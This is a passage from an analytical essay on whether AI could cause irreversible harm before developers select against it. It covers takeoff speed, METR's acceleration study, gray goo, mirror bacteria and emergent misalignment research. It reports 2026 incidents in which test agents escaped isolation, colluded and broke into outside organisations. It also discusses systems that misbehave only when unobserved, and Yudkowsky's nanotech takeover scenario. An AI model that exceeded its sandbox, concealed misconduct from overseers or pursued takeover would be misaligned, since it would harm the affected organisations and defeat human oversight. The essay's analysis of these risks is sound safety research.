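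These are good reasons to doubt a sudden jump to godlike intelligence, but they don't answer the timing objection. Thorstad has in mind a gap like the one between people and mice, and a system might be able to do irreversible harm well before it was that far ahead of us. He says himself that diminishing returns may not seriously hinder research that goes only "a hop, skip or jump beyond current knowledge". Factories would slow down any system that had to build new equipment, but a system could also misuse existing equipment or, in the most extreme proposals, build machines that copy themselves.

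### How strong the feedback loop is

The futurist Ramez Naam has argued against a rapid takeoff for over a decade. In *the singularity is still closer than it appears*, Hertling (2014) replied to two of Naam's essays and compared the question to estimating the number of alien civilisations, which depends on a string of probabilities that nobody knows precisely.

In September 2026, Naam estimated that the feedback from better AI to faster AI research would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. In a simple model of this feedback, each improvement in AI leads to a further improvement r times as large. An initial improvement of 1 then produces a total of 1 + r + r² + …, which equals 1/(1 − r) if r is below 1 and grows without limit otherwise. A loop five to ten times too weak has an r of 0.1 to 0.2 and adds only 11% to 25% to the initial improvement. With an r of 0.8, the loop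 would still not sustain itself, but the total improvement would be five times the initial one.

Naam cites OpenAI figures showing that its models, working without help, completed 86% of real research tasks that would take a person less than fifteen minutes. If errors were independent and nobody corrected them, a model would complete twenty such tasks in a row only about 5% of the time. On coding tests by METR, a Berkeley research nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, a leading model succeeded 80% of the time at tasks that take people three hours. Real research is evidently messier than the tests, although Naam acknowledges that the two sets of tasks are not directly comparable.

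He also expects money and computing power to become constraints, because diminishing returns mean that faster progress needs exponentially more of both. Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* reports that the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas similarly found that AI progress has accelerated but that each unit of it costs more than the last. Running more copies of an AI system may not overcome these constraints. Naam, in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, argues that large groups of agents get through many problems faster but gain much less on problems that are too hard for one agent. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* adds that AI systems can cheaply generate and check their own training examples in mathematics and programming but not in most other kinds of work.

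### Measured progress in late 2026

Two months after Naam's first essay, a team from METR published the most direct evidence so far on whether AI is speeding up its own development. The team had spent eleven weeks examining internal data at Anthropic and interviewing its staff. Since October 2025, the company's models had improved on an index of benchmarks at 1.9 times the earlier rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, and guessed that AI assistance accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration.

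Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's warnings that the index measures tasks that are easy to check, and that progress may have been unusually slow between 2023 and 2025, which would make the later rate look more impressive. The estimate also varies from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the method, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from other companies, according to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026).

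Outsiders also cannot check much of the work. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He argued that publishing what drives the speed-up could show other developers how to go faster.

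Naam's argument in September that there was no sign of acceleration yet was a defensible reading of the public record. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi concedes that the released models alone could fit a single jump followed by progress at the old rate, and that it takes the unreleased models to rule this out. But METR's result doesn't refute Naam's larger claim, because the pace could double and stay doubled even if the feedback loop were too weak to sustain itself.

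Employees' estimates illustrate Thorstad's point about slow steps. In informal polls, Anthropic staff reported being around twelve times as productive with the company's best internal model as they would be without AI. METR treated these answers as very weak evidence, but even if they were accurate, they would be consistent with a much smaller overall gain. If AI made 55% of the work twelve times faster and left the rest unchanged, the work as a whole would go about twice as fast. Making that 55% instantaneous would raise the figure only to 2.2, so large further gains would have to come from the remaining 45%. METR saw no significant bottleneck that would prevent further progress over the following year, but it had little confidence in this because it had changed its mind about possible bottlenecks several times during the study.

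Even a modest acceleration may be enough to support the timing objection. If Hall was right that clearly superhuman AI is a decade of ordinary progress away from general AI, doubling the pace would shorten that decade to five years. If the pace then kept doubling every year, it would take a little over two years. In the earlier calculation, even a trait with a growth advantage of 0.5 a year took more than nine years to spread from 1% of systems to half.

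Some readers of the report expect much less time than that. Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron* quotes a filing in which Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" its own definition of dramatic acceleration caused by AI. The essay, written by an OpenAI employee, also repeats criticisms of the METR study, including an observation that spending on computing has grown even faster than the company's capabilities.

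According to thezvi's *Quickly, There's No Time*, Paul Christiano predicted in November 2026 that AI systems might take over within six to twelve months. In 2013, he had argued that patience would win out in the long run. His new forecast is at the alarming end of the range of predictions, and thezvi treats superintelligence in 2027 as a serious possibility but not the most likely outcome.

### Early harm in 2026

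AI agents have already acted against real organisations without permission. Between 11 and 13 July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing on computer security tasks broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. In an August report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...*, METR found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined the attack. According to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July, and four days later OpenAI found that its own agents were probably responsible and took steps to contain them.

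Anthropic disclosed similar cases on 30 July. Three of its models had broken into three real organisations, in some cases as early as April, during security tests that its staff had set up incorrectly. Harmful software from one model ran on 15 systems, according to the Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). The company reported a fourth incident in September.

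The Hugging Face attack is a clear example of cooperation without moral concern. Hundreds of agents shared information and worked together in a way that harmed an outside organisation. About 500 agents did not take part. Selection depends on differences of this kind, though some agents may have stayed out because they had nothing to contribute rather than because they objected.

The incidents also weaken one reason for expecting more time. Naam is probably right that agents that often fail cannot yet carry out long research projects alone, because every step has to work. But an attack by many agents needs only one of them to succeed. If 700 agents each had an independent 1% chance of finding a way in, the chance that at least one would succeed would be 99.9%. Unreliability may therefore hold back self-improvement much more than it holds back harm.

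But none of these cases came close to irreversible harm. The companies contained them, and the victims survived. The agents were taking tests of their ability to break into computers, so their conduct is weaker evidence of what they would do in ordinary work. METR judged that the agents in the Hugging Face case were mainly trying to understand how the test was scored, and there is no sign that they were trying to gain lasting power over anyone.

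The incidents also don't establish what value of h to use in the race calculation. If one incident in a thousand became irreversible, ten a year would make the yearly risk about 1%, and fifty a year about 5%. The number of incidents is partly observable, but the fraction that could become irreversible can only be guessed, and it probably rises as systems become more capable.

The record is encouraging in that these failures were survivable and people learned from them, which is how selection by developers is supposed to work. OpenAI paused some training afterwards. But learning can be slower than development. Anthropic took until the end of July to disclose misconduct that went back to April. According to The Indian Express, it then finished training three more internal models between July and October. If developers take three months to discover a fault and finish a new model every month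 or two, they may have trained one or two successors before they know what to correct. AI assistance can shorten the time between models without shortening the time it takes to discover harm.

### When punishment teaches concealment

Conn also objected to Chorost that punishment might teach AI systems to deceive, just as children learn that they can avoid trouble by not getting caught. People also can't punish harm they don't recognise as harm.

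Suppose that out of 2,000 candidate systems, 180 misbehave openly and 20 misbehave only when nobody is likely to notice. Developers then discard 95% of the open offenders and 10% of the hidden ones. This leaves nine open offenders and 18 hidden ones, so the total has fallen from 200 to 27. But hidden offenders now make up two-thirds of the total instead of a tenth, and further screening of the same kind will remove few of them.

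Developers would still be right to discard the open offenders, but it would be dangerous to treat the fall in visible misconduct as a measure of how much the systems care about others. Punishing a system for the misconduct people see, and then training it further, could also turn an open offender into a hidden one. The true improvement would then be smaller than in this example.

Hall could easily imagine AI systems repeating the arms race in which humans got better at both deceiving and detecting deception. He hoped that honest systems would win it by remembering more and letting others inspect their programs. Such inspection requires inspectors who can tell from a program what it will do, including in new situations. Until they can, penalties for visible misconduct may remove many of the small failures people would learn from, and leave the remaining offenders undiscovered until they are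 powerful enough to do more damage.

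## Self-replicating nanomachines as an early catastrophe

Irreversible harm can occur before selection takes effect only if some early system has a way to cause it. The classic example is a replicator, a machine too small to see that can build copies of itself from almost any material around it. The idea grew out of molecular manufacturing, a proposal by the engineer Eric Drexler. Ordinary chemistry relies on random collisions between molecules in a liquid or gas, whereas Drexler wanted tiny machinery to hold reactive molecules in chosen positions and join them piece by piece. In a conversation that the grantmaker Open Philanthropy (2015) wrote up, he pointed out that "nanotechnology" now often refers to largely unrelated work on materials and very small devices.

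### From assemblers to gray goo

Others had imagined such machines before Drexler. In a 1972 lecture quoted in Freitas and Merkle's *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (2004), the physicist Freeman Dyson predicted that people would learn to build self-reproducing machines in the next century. But Drexler's *Engines of Creation* (1986) made the danger famous. The book described "assemblers", molecular machines that could build almost anything, including more assemblers. Drexler warned that tough artificial "bacteria" able to eat anything could outcompete real ones and "reduce the biosphere to dust in a matter of days".

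The scenario became known as gray goo, although the machines need not be gray or gooey. Drexler explained the name by saying that replicators could be superior in an evolutionary sense without being valuable. He was describing a catastrophic case of selection, in which the machines that copy themselves best win regardless of their other traits.

Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, brought the scenario to a much wider audience in Wired magazine in April 2000. Drexler had suggested defensive nanomachines that would work as an immune system for the biosphere, but Joy feared that they could malfunction and attack the biosphere. Hughes (2007) recounts in *Global Technology Regulation and Potentially Apocalyptic Technological Threats* that Joy proposed that people "relinquish" the most dangerous new technologies. The campaign group ETC later called for a moratorium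 on all nanotechnology research.

Chris Phoenix and Drexler's *Safe Exponential Manufacturing* (2004) argued that useful molecular manufacturing doesn't need free-living replicators. A factory can expand its output by making parts for more factories while every machine in it stays fixed in place and depends on purified chemicals, power and instructions supplied from outside. Such machines could not move about, live off natural resources or mutate. Phoenix and Drexler thought governments should ban anything resembling a dangerous replicator, and that manufacturers would lose nothing from the ban. They worried more about ordinary weapons made with the new technology.

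The publisher's press release, *Nanotechnology pioneer slays 'grey goo' myths* (2004), said that runaway replicators were physically possible but could not be built with the tools of the day. In *You have been 'grey gooed'*, Drexler (2004) complained that fear of them had distracted from more serious questions, such as strategic competition.

After 2004, the plausible culprit was someone who built destructive nanomachines on purpose, rather than a careless laboratory. Robert Freitas, a nanotechnology researcher, had already argued that machines able to consume the biosphere would be so hard to design that they were very unlikely to arise by accident.

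### Thirty-six doublings

The fear comes from how fast such machines could multiply. Drexler calculated that a molecular manufacturing system could make its own mass in about 1,000 seconds. If a machine and all its copies replicated at that rate, their number would double 36 times in ten hours, turning one machine into 2³⁶, or about 69 billion.

*Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations* (Freitas, 2000) is the most careful attempt to work out what would happen if self-replicating nanomachines began consuming the environment, or "ecophagy". Freitas estimated that the simplest workable replicator would contain about 70 million atoms, so 69 billion replicators would weigh only about a tenth of a milligram.

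But turning all the carbon in living things into machines would take only about 109 doublings, or 30 hours at the same rate. Two hours before the end, the machines would have used less than 1% of that carbon. Freitas thought a replicator designed only to copy itself might take as little as 100 seconds per copy, compared with 15 to 20 minutes for the fastest bacteria. If nothing slowed them down, such machines would finish in two to three hours.

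### What stops the doubling

Their growth always slows down, because a machine can copy itself only if there is food within reach. Once a colony has eaten its surroundings, only the machines at the edge can copy themselves, so the colony grows much more slowly than by doubling. Freitas assumed that the machines would drift at about the average speed of the wind, 10 metres a second. At that speed they would cover the Earth in about a month from a single starting point, in three days from a hundred evenly spaced points, and in 40 minutes from a million. Distance therefore protects the biosphere much better from an accident in one place than from someone who plans ahead and releases the machines in many places.

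The machines would also need the right ingredients. Published designs contained 4% to 8% sulfur by weight, but the human body contains only about 0.2%. Waiting for enough sulfur could make copying up to 41 times slower, although a better design might use less. Energy is another constraint. Rocks contain hardly any that a machine could use, so Freitas considered the ground fairly safe. Living matter could supply both materials and energy, and on land it holds roughly ten times as much energy as the sunlight that falls on it in a day.

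Freitas found that heat sets the strictest limit. He assumed that making a kilogram of machinery would release about 100 megajoules, Drexler's figure for methods that don't try hard to save energy. The Earth gets rid of heat by radiating it into space, and the amount it radiates rises with the fourth power of its temperature. Freitas took the starting temperature as 281 kelvin (8°C) and the incoming solar power as 1.75 × 10¹⁷ watts. If the surface warms by 4 degrees, the extra heat it can radiate is

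1.75 × 10¹⁷ × [(285/281)⁴ − 1] ≈ 10¹⁶ watts

A power of 10¹⁶ watts is about 500 times what humanity uses. At 10¹⁶ watts, processing the entire biosphere, which weighs about 5 × 10¹⁵ kilograms and would release 5 × 10²³ joules of heat, would take about 20 months. This is Freitas's best-known result, but it may be too reassuring, because he estimates that only the carbon, about 23% of the total, could become machines. If the heat comes only from building those machines, the same calculation gives four to five months.

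Faster machines would run hotter. Even if they heated the Earth's surface to the boiling point of water, the last doubling alone would take about 12 days, and at higher temperatures they would boil the living things they fed on. Drexler's "matter of days" is therefore close to impossible for machines of this kind. Freitas calculated that extremely efficient machines, which would release a thousandth as much heat, could complete the last doubling in about 1,000 seconds, but he knew of no design that came near that efficiency.

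The heat limit also takes effect early. Machines that copy themselves every 100 seconds and must keep the average temperature below 300 kelvin (27°C) would reach the limit after taking over 0.001% of living matter. The limit would stretch the remaining 17 doublings from less than half an hour to about seven months. Freitas concluded that people monitoring for the machines would notice in time and could respond with nanomachines of their own. Very slow replicators would produce less heat, but below a rate somewhere between 0.4% and 10% of the biosphere a year, plants could grow back as fast as the replicators ate them.

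These are good reasons to doubt that nanomachines could consume the biosphere undetected, but much weaker reasons to doubt that they could kill people, which would take far fewer machines. By Freitas's figures, making a thousand tonnes of them would release about as much energy as humanity uses in five seconds, which no satellite would detect. The defence he proposed also requires the defenders to have comparable nanotechnology, but if an AI system had invented the machines, it might be the only one with that technology.

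### Smalley against Drexler

The Nobel Prize-winning chemist Richard Smalley thought the argument was moot because assemblers could not work. He argued in Scientific American in 2001 that an assembler would need fingers to control every atom around a reaction. Fingers made of atoms would be too fat to fit, and the atoms they carried would stick to them. The Foresight Institute, which Drexler co-founded, quotes him as saying that putting every atom in its place would require "magic fingers". The institute suggests that he wanted to dismiss Joy's fears because they threatened government funding.

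Drexler answered in an open letter in April 2003 that he had never proposed such fingers. He wrote that his machines would bring whole reactive molecules together, much as enzymes do, and that the ribosome, which builds proteins in cells from genetic instructions, showed that programmable assembly was possible. That December, Chemical & Engineering News printed an exchange between the two men. Baum (2003) introduced it in *Nanotechnology* as a dispute over a question fundamental to the field.

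Smalley changed his argument during the exchange. *Grey goo is unlikely* reproduces the passage in which he accepted that reactions could be controlled precisely, but only with "something very much like an enzyme". Enzymes work in water, and he didn't see how they could make the hard, dry materials Drexler wanted. Drexler replied that his machines would be dry and solid and would not use enzymes. By then they were largely talking past each other, since Smalley was asking which known chemistry could do the job and Drexler was describing a chemistry that nobody had yet tried. The New Atlantis (2004) published the view that nobody had sustained a scientific case against Drexler, which was fair, although nobody had demonstrated his machines either.

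Two official reviews took intermediate positions. In 2004 the Royal Society and the Royal Academy of Engineering told the British government they saw no evidence that anyone would build self-replicating nanomachines in the foreseeable future, and pointed regulators to nearer risks such as inhaled nanoparticles. In *A Matter of Size* (2006), a National Research Council committee examined, at the US government's request, whether manufacturing by molecular self-assembly was feasible. The committee accepted that one could calculate what Drexler's systems might do. But according to its concluding paragraph, reprinted in *Molecular manufacturing* (2010), it thought nobody could reliably predict their eventual speed, error rates or efficiency. It recommended funding experiments that could test the theory.

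### What experimenters have built

Hardly anyone followed that recommendation. *"Diamondoid bacteria" nanobots* (2023), by a computational physicist who writes as titotal, traces what happened. Freitas and Ralph Merkle started a project called the Nanofactory Collaboration in the early 2000s. They planned to master placing atoms on diamond and assembling complex structures by 2023, and to have commercial nanofactories by 2030. As far as titotal could tell, all the project's listed publications were theoretical or computational.

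One of these studies simulated a tool that places a pair of carbon atoms on a diamond surface. At that scale, a tool has to form a chemical bond with its load and then break the bond at the right moment, which titotal compares to laying bricks with your hand glued to each one. The carbon pair was at least as likely to come away with the tool as to stay on the surface, a problem very close to Smalley's "sticky fingers" objection. A tool with a germanium tip failed four times out of five, and one with a silicon tip failed every time. A later paper claimed that the germanium tool worked every time in a better simulation, which titotal found hard to believe.

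Only one experimental team joined, led by Philip Moriarty of the University of Nottingham, who had criticized Drexler's ideas. The team gave up on diamond after ten months because the surface is extraordinarily difficult to image, which makes it hard to see whether an atom has landed on it. They moved to silicon and made a tiny mechanical switch.

Other kinds of molecular machines have done better. In 2003 researchers moved selected silicon atoms using mechanical force alone, which counts against Smalley's strongest claims. Chemists have built molecular cars with a top speed of about 300 nanometres an hour. The inventors of molecular lifts, muscles and axles won the 2016 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. A British team made a chemical arm that picks up a molecule and sets it down somewhere else.

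titotal considers nanotechnology based on DNA the most promising area. Researchers can design DNA strands that fold themselves into boxes, flasks and other shapes, and one team used a DNA device against tumours in mice. In 2023 a group that included Paul Chaikin of New York University reported DNA robots that could position parts and join them into copies of themselves. But the experimenters supplied the parts and controlled each step with heat and ultraviolet light, so these robots belong in Phoenix and Drexler's factory rather than in the wild. As of 2026, nobody has publicly shown a non-biological machine that can live off its surroundings and multiply, or a tested design for one.

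Bacteria already consume material from their surroundings and copy themselves. The gray goo scenario adds a machine that is tougher than a bacterium, can feed on a wider range of materials, and is still as good at copying itself. Evolution hasn't produced that combination in billions of years, possibly because it is impossible or because evolution can't reach it in small steps.

### Yudkowsky's scenario

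Humans may be decades away from such machines, but a far more capable mind might not be. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, worried about gray goo in the late 1990s before he turned to AI. In *AGI Ruin* (2022) he described how a superintelligent system might kill everyone with nanomachines. The scenario has five premises:

1. An AI system becomes far better than people at designing molecular machinery, and needs much less experimental evidence than they would.
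2. It gets access to the internet and pays or deceives people into handling materials for it.
3. Commercial laboratories make the biological molecules it orders without recognising what they are for.
4. Simple machines made from these molecules can build much tougher ones, which copy themselves using air and sunlight.
5. The tougher machines spread unnoticed and kill everyone at about the same time.

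Yudkowsky calls this a lower bound, meaning that a superintelligence could do at least this much and would probably find something better. He also thinks people have to make AI safe on the "first critical try", the first time they run a system that could kill everyone if it were unaligned. They can learn from the failures of weaker systems, but not from a failure on that try. This is the most extreme form of the timing objection, because failures go from harmless to fatal in a single step.

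The AI break-ins of 2026 make the second premise easier to believe. The third depends on how well suppliers check their orders and customers, which people can improve.

To support the first premise, Yudkowsky points to AlphaZero, which surpassed human knowledge of Go after about a day of self-play. He also recalls that critics doubted even a superintelligence could predict how proteins fold, and stopped objecting after the AI system AlphaFold 2 largely did it. But AlphaZero was given the exact rules of Go and could play as many games as it needed. AlphaFold 2 was trained on more than a hundred thousand protein structures that laboratories had worked out over half a century. No comparable archive exists for diamond machines, and the equations of quantum mechanics, though known, are too hard to solve exactly for anything so large.

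The fourth premise is the weakest. titotal found that Yudkowsky had apparently coined the term "diamondoid bacteria" himself, and that no scientific literature used it. Building such a machine would require working out how to place one pair of atoms, then placing millions more without the tools sticking together. The machine would also need ways to gather raw materials, power itself and move. titotal doubted that starting with protein machines would help much, since a wobbly biological arm is a worse mount for a precise tool than the computer-controlled instruments scientists already use. titotal guessed that, at the current rate of research, Drexler's kind of nanotechnology was at least 60 years away, if it was possible at all.

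That rate was very slow, however. The field had a single experimental team, which spent ten months on diamond, so we can infer little from its record about what thousands of capable researchers, human or AI, could do. The slow progress over 60 years may be due to neglect as much as difficulty. One commenter on the essay knew of two or three private companies still pursuing the idea.

### How long the experiments would take

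titotal's main reason for doubting that AI would change this was that experiments take time. A program can play a hundred thousand games of Go in a minute. An accurate simulation of a few molecules can take days or weeks on a supercomputer, and a laboratory has to order parts, prepare samples and find out why the last attempt failed. An AI system could automate much of this with robots, but it would have to get the robots built first, without any help from nanotechnology.

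A commenter replied that a delay of weeks or months would hardly matter to a patient AI that could work undetected. A delay of years might matter, because by then rival systems could also be trying to take over, and some would probably make rash attempts that failed and warned people. The speed of the experiments therefore helps determine whether people get that warning before a serious attempt succeeds.

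By 2026, AI had cut the number of experiments that some kinds of research require far more than it had cut the time each one takes. In 2025, for example, Martin Pacesa and colleagues reported that when they designed proteins with BindCraft, their AI method, between 10% and 100% of those they tested stuck to their intended target, depending on the target. Older methods often required screening thousands of candidates. A laboratory has to test about 3,000 designs for a 95% chance of at least one success if one in a thousand works, but only 29 if one in ten does. Each test still takes as long as before, but a project that once needed many rounds of testing may now need only one.

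Robots can also speed up the experiments. In 2023 Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory reported that its A-Lab had made 41 of 58 target materials in 17 days with almost no supervision. Other chemists examined the data and argued that none of the materials was new. So automated laboratories can run experiments quickly, but the results are of little use until someone interprets them correctly. Stronger models may have become better at interpreting them since then.

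If three-quarters of titotal's 60 years would go on thinking, calculating and writing, and AI made all of that instantaneous, fifteen years of laboratory work would remain. Finishing that work in one year would require running experiments fifteen times faster or running far more of them in parallel. Both are conceivable, but both need a lot of equipment, which people could notice. A system that could get everything right from theory would need none of that equipment. Yudkowsky and his critics disagree mainly about whether theory alone is enough, and nothing AI has done in chemistry so far shows that it is.

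### If the mechanism is only an example

Many readers of titotal's essay objected that Yudkowsky had offered nanomachines as an illustration, and that a superintelligence that couldn't build them would find another way. One compared the situation to having a brilliant saboteur on board a ship, who would still be a danger to the passengers even if an engineer proved that he couldn't blow up the boilers.

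Others answered that the passengers should worry at least slightly less, particularly if people had kept citing the boilers as the clearest way he could do it. They have the better argument. Suppose you think a hostile superintelligence has a 50% chance of finding a way to kill everyone, and that this chance comes from ten independent, equally likely methods. Each method then has a chance of about 7%, and ruling one out lowers the total to about 46%. If the reason for ruling it out also applies to the others, the total should fall further. The slowness of experiments is such a reason, because it would hold back most plans that depend on inventing new physical technology, though not plans that use existing technology.

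Another commenter wrote that killing everyone wouldn't require diamond machines, because highly engineered bacteria might be enough. titotal's essay comes close to conceding this when it says that natural bacteria are bigger and more fragile than the imaginary nanofactories but have the advantage that they exist.

### Mirror bacteria

In December 2024, the year after titotal's essay, 38 scientists described a danger of this kind, mirror bacteria, in the journal Science. Many of the molecules in living things could exist in two mirror-image forms, like a left and a right hand, and life uses almost exclusively one form of each. A mirror bacterium would be made entirely of the opposite forms. None exists, and the scientists warned that nobody should create one unless compelling evidence emerged that it would be safe.

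They were concerned that the immune systems of people, animals and plants, and the natural predators of bacteria, might largely fail to recognise such an organism. According to WHO's *Questions and answers on mirror biology and mirror life* (2026), mirror life could plausibly cause catastrophic harm and irreversible ecological disruption. Treatments for people might be possible, though extremely difficult to develop, but it probably wouldn't be possible to protect every other species at risk. WHO sees few benefits that researchers couldn't get more safely in other ways.

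The warning could be wrong. *Biological risk from the mirror world* stresses that it is a prediction about organisms nobody has studied, and that they might be much less dangerous or even harmless. JCVI's *Researchers call for global discussion about possible risks from "mirror bacteria"* (2024) puts the technology at least a decade away, and Think Global Health's *Mirror Life*, by two of the scientists who issued the warning, gives a range of 10 to 30 years. In March 2026, however, the United Nations' scientific advisory board found that the ability to develop mirror life was growing and that further progress could make it cheaper, according to BBC Science Focus.

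Mirror bacteria are a more credible threat than gray goo because they would only have to survive where their natural enemies were ineffective. They wouldn't have to eat everything, withstand anything or copy themselves in 1,000 seconds. WHO explains that evolution could not produce mirror life, because it works in small steps and could not reverse all of an organism's molecules at once. A designer could reverse them all, so the absence of catastrophic replicators in the long history of life on Earth is weak evidence about what engineers might produce.

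People have responded well so far. Some of the scientists who signed the warning had worked towards mirror life, and according to The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror*, nobody is believed to be trying to create mirror bacteria now. ECOticias reports that UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a moratorium on mirror cells and that two foundations have ruled out funding work to create them. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) proposes an international code of conduct, followed later by regulation of the key technologies. By the four conditions for influence, this looks like a real case, since the researchers could have continued but chose not to because they foresaw the danger. Whether the effect will last is still unknown.

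This kind of restraint depends on few people having the necessary skills, and on those people talking to one another. AI could weaken it by giving the skills to people outside that community, or by shortening a decade of difficult research. A code of conduct wouldn't restrain an unaligned system, though for now the system would still need access to a laboratory run by people.

### Whether the argument needs nanotechnology

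The timing objection doesn't depend on nanomachines, which are only one way that irreversible harm might come first, and probably not the most likely. Engineered organisms could also cause such harm, as could a system that used a decisive advantage to seize power, possibly without any new technology.

The harm need not be fast in absolute terms either. A replicator that doubled once a week would go from one copy to 69 billion in 36 weeks, and an organism that spread slowly could become impossible to remove long before anyone understood what it was doing. The danger depends on whether the point of no return comes before people notice and respond. Freitas's work is most useful here because it identifies heat as a signal that would reveal some replicators, but other dangers would need other kinds of monitoring.

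But in Yudkowsky's scenario, nanotechnology also frees the AI system from depending on people, which a pathogen can't do. A system that killed everyone with a disease would soon shut down, because nobody would be left to run the power stations or replace broken chips. To survive, it would first need robots and factories that could maintain and reproduce themselves. Tiny machines that built everything from air and sunlight would provide this almost immediately. Without them, the AI would have to rely on ordinary industrial growth, which Thorstad expects to be slow, and people could see much of it happening.

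Giving up on nanomachines therefore lowers the chance of an early catastrophe that is sudden and deliberate and leaves an AI in charge. It has much less effect on the chance that people use AI to make something catastrophic, or that a reckless AI does so without planning for what comes after.

*AI safety as Grey Goo in disguise* argues that people who worry about AI kept the gray goo picture of catastrophe and changed only its cause. Without that picture, a slowly developing AI might be more dangerous than a sudden one. A system that was very powerful from the start would have little use for the atoms in human bodies and might keep people alive as a bargaining chip, but a weaker one would have to compete with them for years, possibly through war. A reply to the post points out that gray goo is frightening because it would consume everything that people need. It is unknown how far an AI system's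 needs would overlap with human needs, and a slow rise would at least leave more time to find a compromise.

People can make particular methods harder to use, for example by screening orders for biological molecules or by not creating mirror life. In the ten-method example, each such step reduced the risk by only about four percentage points. Changing what AI systems are disposed to do would reduce the risk from all ten methods at once, provided that the change persisted as the systems became more powerful.

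## Whether early training choices shape later AI systems

Making AI systems care about others would protect people only if the change survived further training and carried over to later models. Developers train a language model in stages. Pretraining gradually adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output, so that it gets better at predicting the next word in a huge body of text, mostly from the web. Fine-tuning continues this process on a much smaller set of examples of the behaviour developers want. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own answers, a person or program scores them, and training makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. Post-training covers everything after pretraining.

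In *Path dependence in ML inductive biases* (2022), Vivek Hebbar and Evan Hubinger asked how much a finished model's behaviour depends on the details of its training. If path dependence is high, small changes to training can greatly alter how the model acts in situations unlike those it trained on, whereas if it is low, training leads to much the same model whatever it learned first. Joe Carlsmith describes an extreme case of low path dependence in *Arguments for/against scheming that focus on the path that SGD takes*. If the training process favours one kind of model and can always reach it, enough training will produce that kind of model regardless of the path.

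High path dependence would make early checks more useful, because a trait found halfway through training would probably still be there at the end. But two companies using nearly the same method might get very different models. Low path dependence would make results more consistent, but a safety property that looked stable could vanish late in training, when a more efficient mechanism replaced the one behind it. Hebbar and Hubinger were mostly agnostic about which was the case. One commenter would have bet heavily on "basically no path dependence" in most models of the time, while others thought it varied between training processes.

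How much influence people have depends partly on whether differences between AI systems come from accidents, such as the order of the training examples, or from choices, such as what the examples contain.

### Accidents of training

The best-known experiment on accidents of training is described in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together* (McCoy, Min and Linzen, 2019). The researchers fine-tuned 100 copies of BERT, an early Google language model, to judge whether one sentence implies another. The copies differed only in the order of the training examples and in the random starting values of the small component that gives the final answer. On new examples similar to the training examples, every copy scored between 83.6% and 84.8%.

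The researchers then tried sentences designed to expose copies that take the shortcut of assuming a sentence implies any other sentence made from the same words. Such a copy concludes from "the doctor visited the lawyer" that the lawyer visited the doctor. On swaps like this one, the copies' accuracy ranged from 0% to 66.2%, when guessing would have given 50%.

According to *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023), later researchers found that the copies that used grammar and those that used the shortcut also occupied separate "basins". Gradually changing the parameters of one kind into those of the other would make performance worse along the way. Training had led to one of two stable results, as in an urn where either colour can take over.

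Runs usually differ much less on familiar tests. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) describes 1,000 fine-tuning runs for each of two sizes of BERT. After adjusting for chance in the choice of test questions, the standard deviation of the runs' scores was about 0.2 percentage points for the smaller model and 2.1 for the larger. This is consistent with McCoy's result, since his copies also performed similarly until he tested them on something unfamiliar.

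A similar pattern appeared in a much newer model. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned ten copies of GPT-4.1 on 3,000 harmless examples and 90 answers that fitted Hitler's biography. They added an instruction about role-playing to explain the odd answers, hoping that the model would not adopt the character elsewhere. Without such an instruction, seven of the ten copies called themselves Hitler in at most 1% of answers. But with the instruction "When roleplaying, be funny!", some copies never did so and others did so 90% of the time. The copies differed only in their random seeds, the numbers that determine chance events in training.

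There is also evidence for low path dependence. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) trained a model on risky financial advice, using different schedules for how fast its parameters change. They checked whether any schedule let the model learn the advice equally well but behave better on other topics, and found no meaningful difference. They tested only one dataset this way, and the schedule is only one of the training details that can vary.

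Accidents therefore seem to matter most in unusual situations, which ordinary tests are least likely to cover. A model could match its predecessor on every standard test and still behave differently in an emergency.

### Narrow training with broad effects

The content of the training examples can have much larger effects. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on about 6,000 coding requests paired with code containing security flaws. The model then began giving malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, which Betley's group called emergent misalignment. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) gives the rate of such answers as about 20% for GPT-4o and 50% for the more capable GPT-4.1.

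Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, reproduced the effect at OpenAI and also produced it by training models on bad advice about health, law and car maintenance. When they asked a model trained on bad car advice for quick ways to make money, its suggestions included robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme. Reinforcement learning had the same effect when an AI grader rewarded wrong answers. The grader's scores contain far less information than written examples, so the researchers inferred that training can easily produce broad misconduct, perhaps because the model already represents it.

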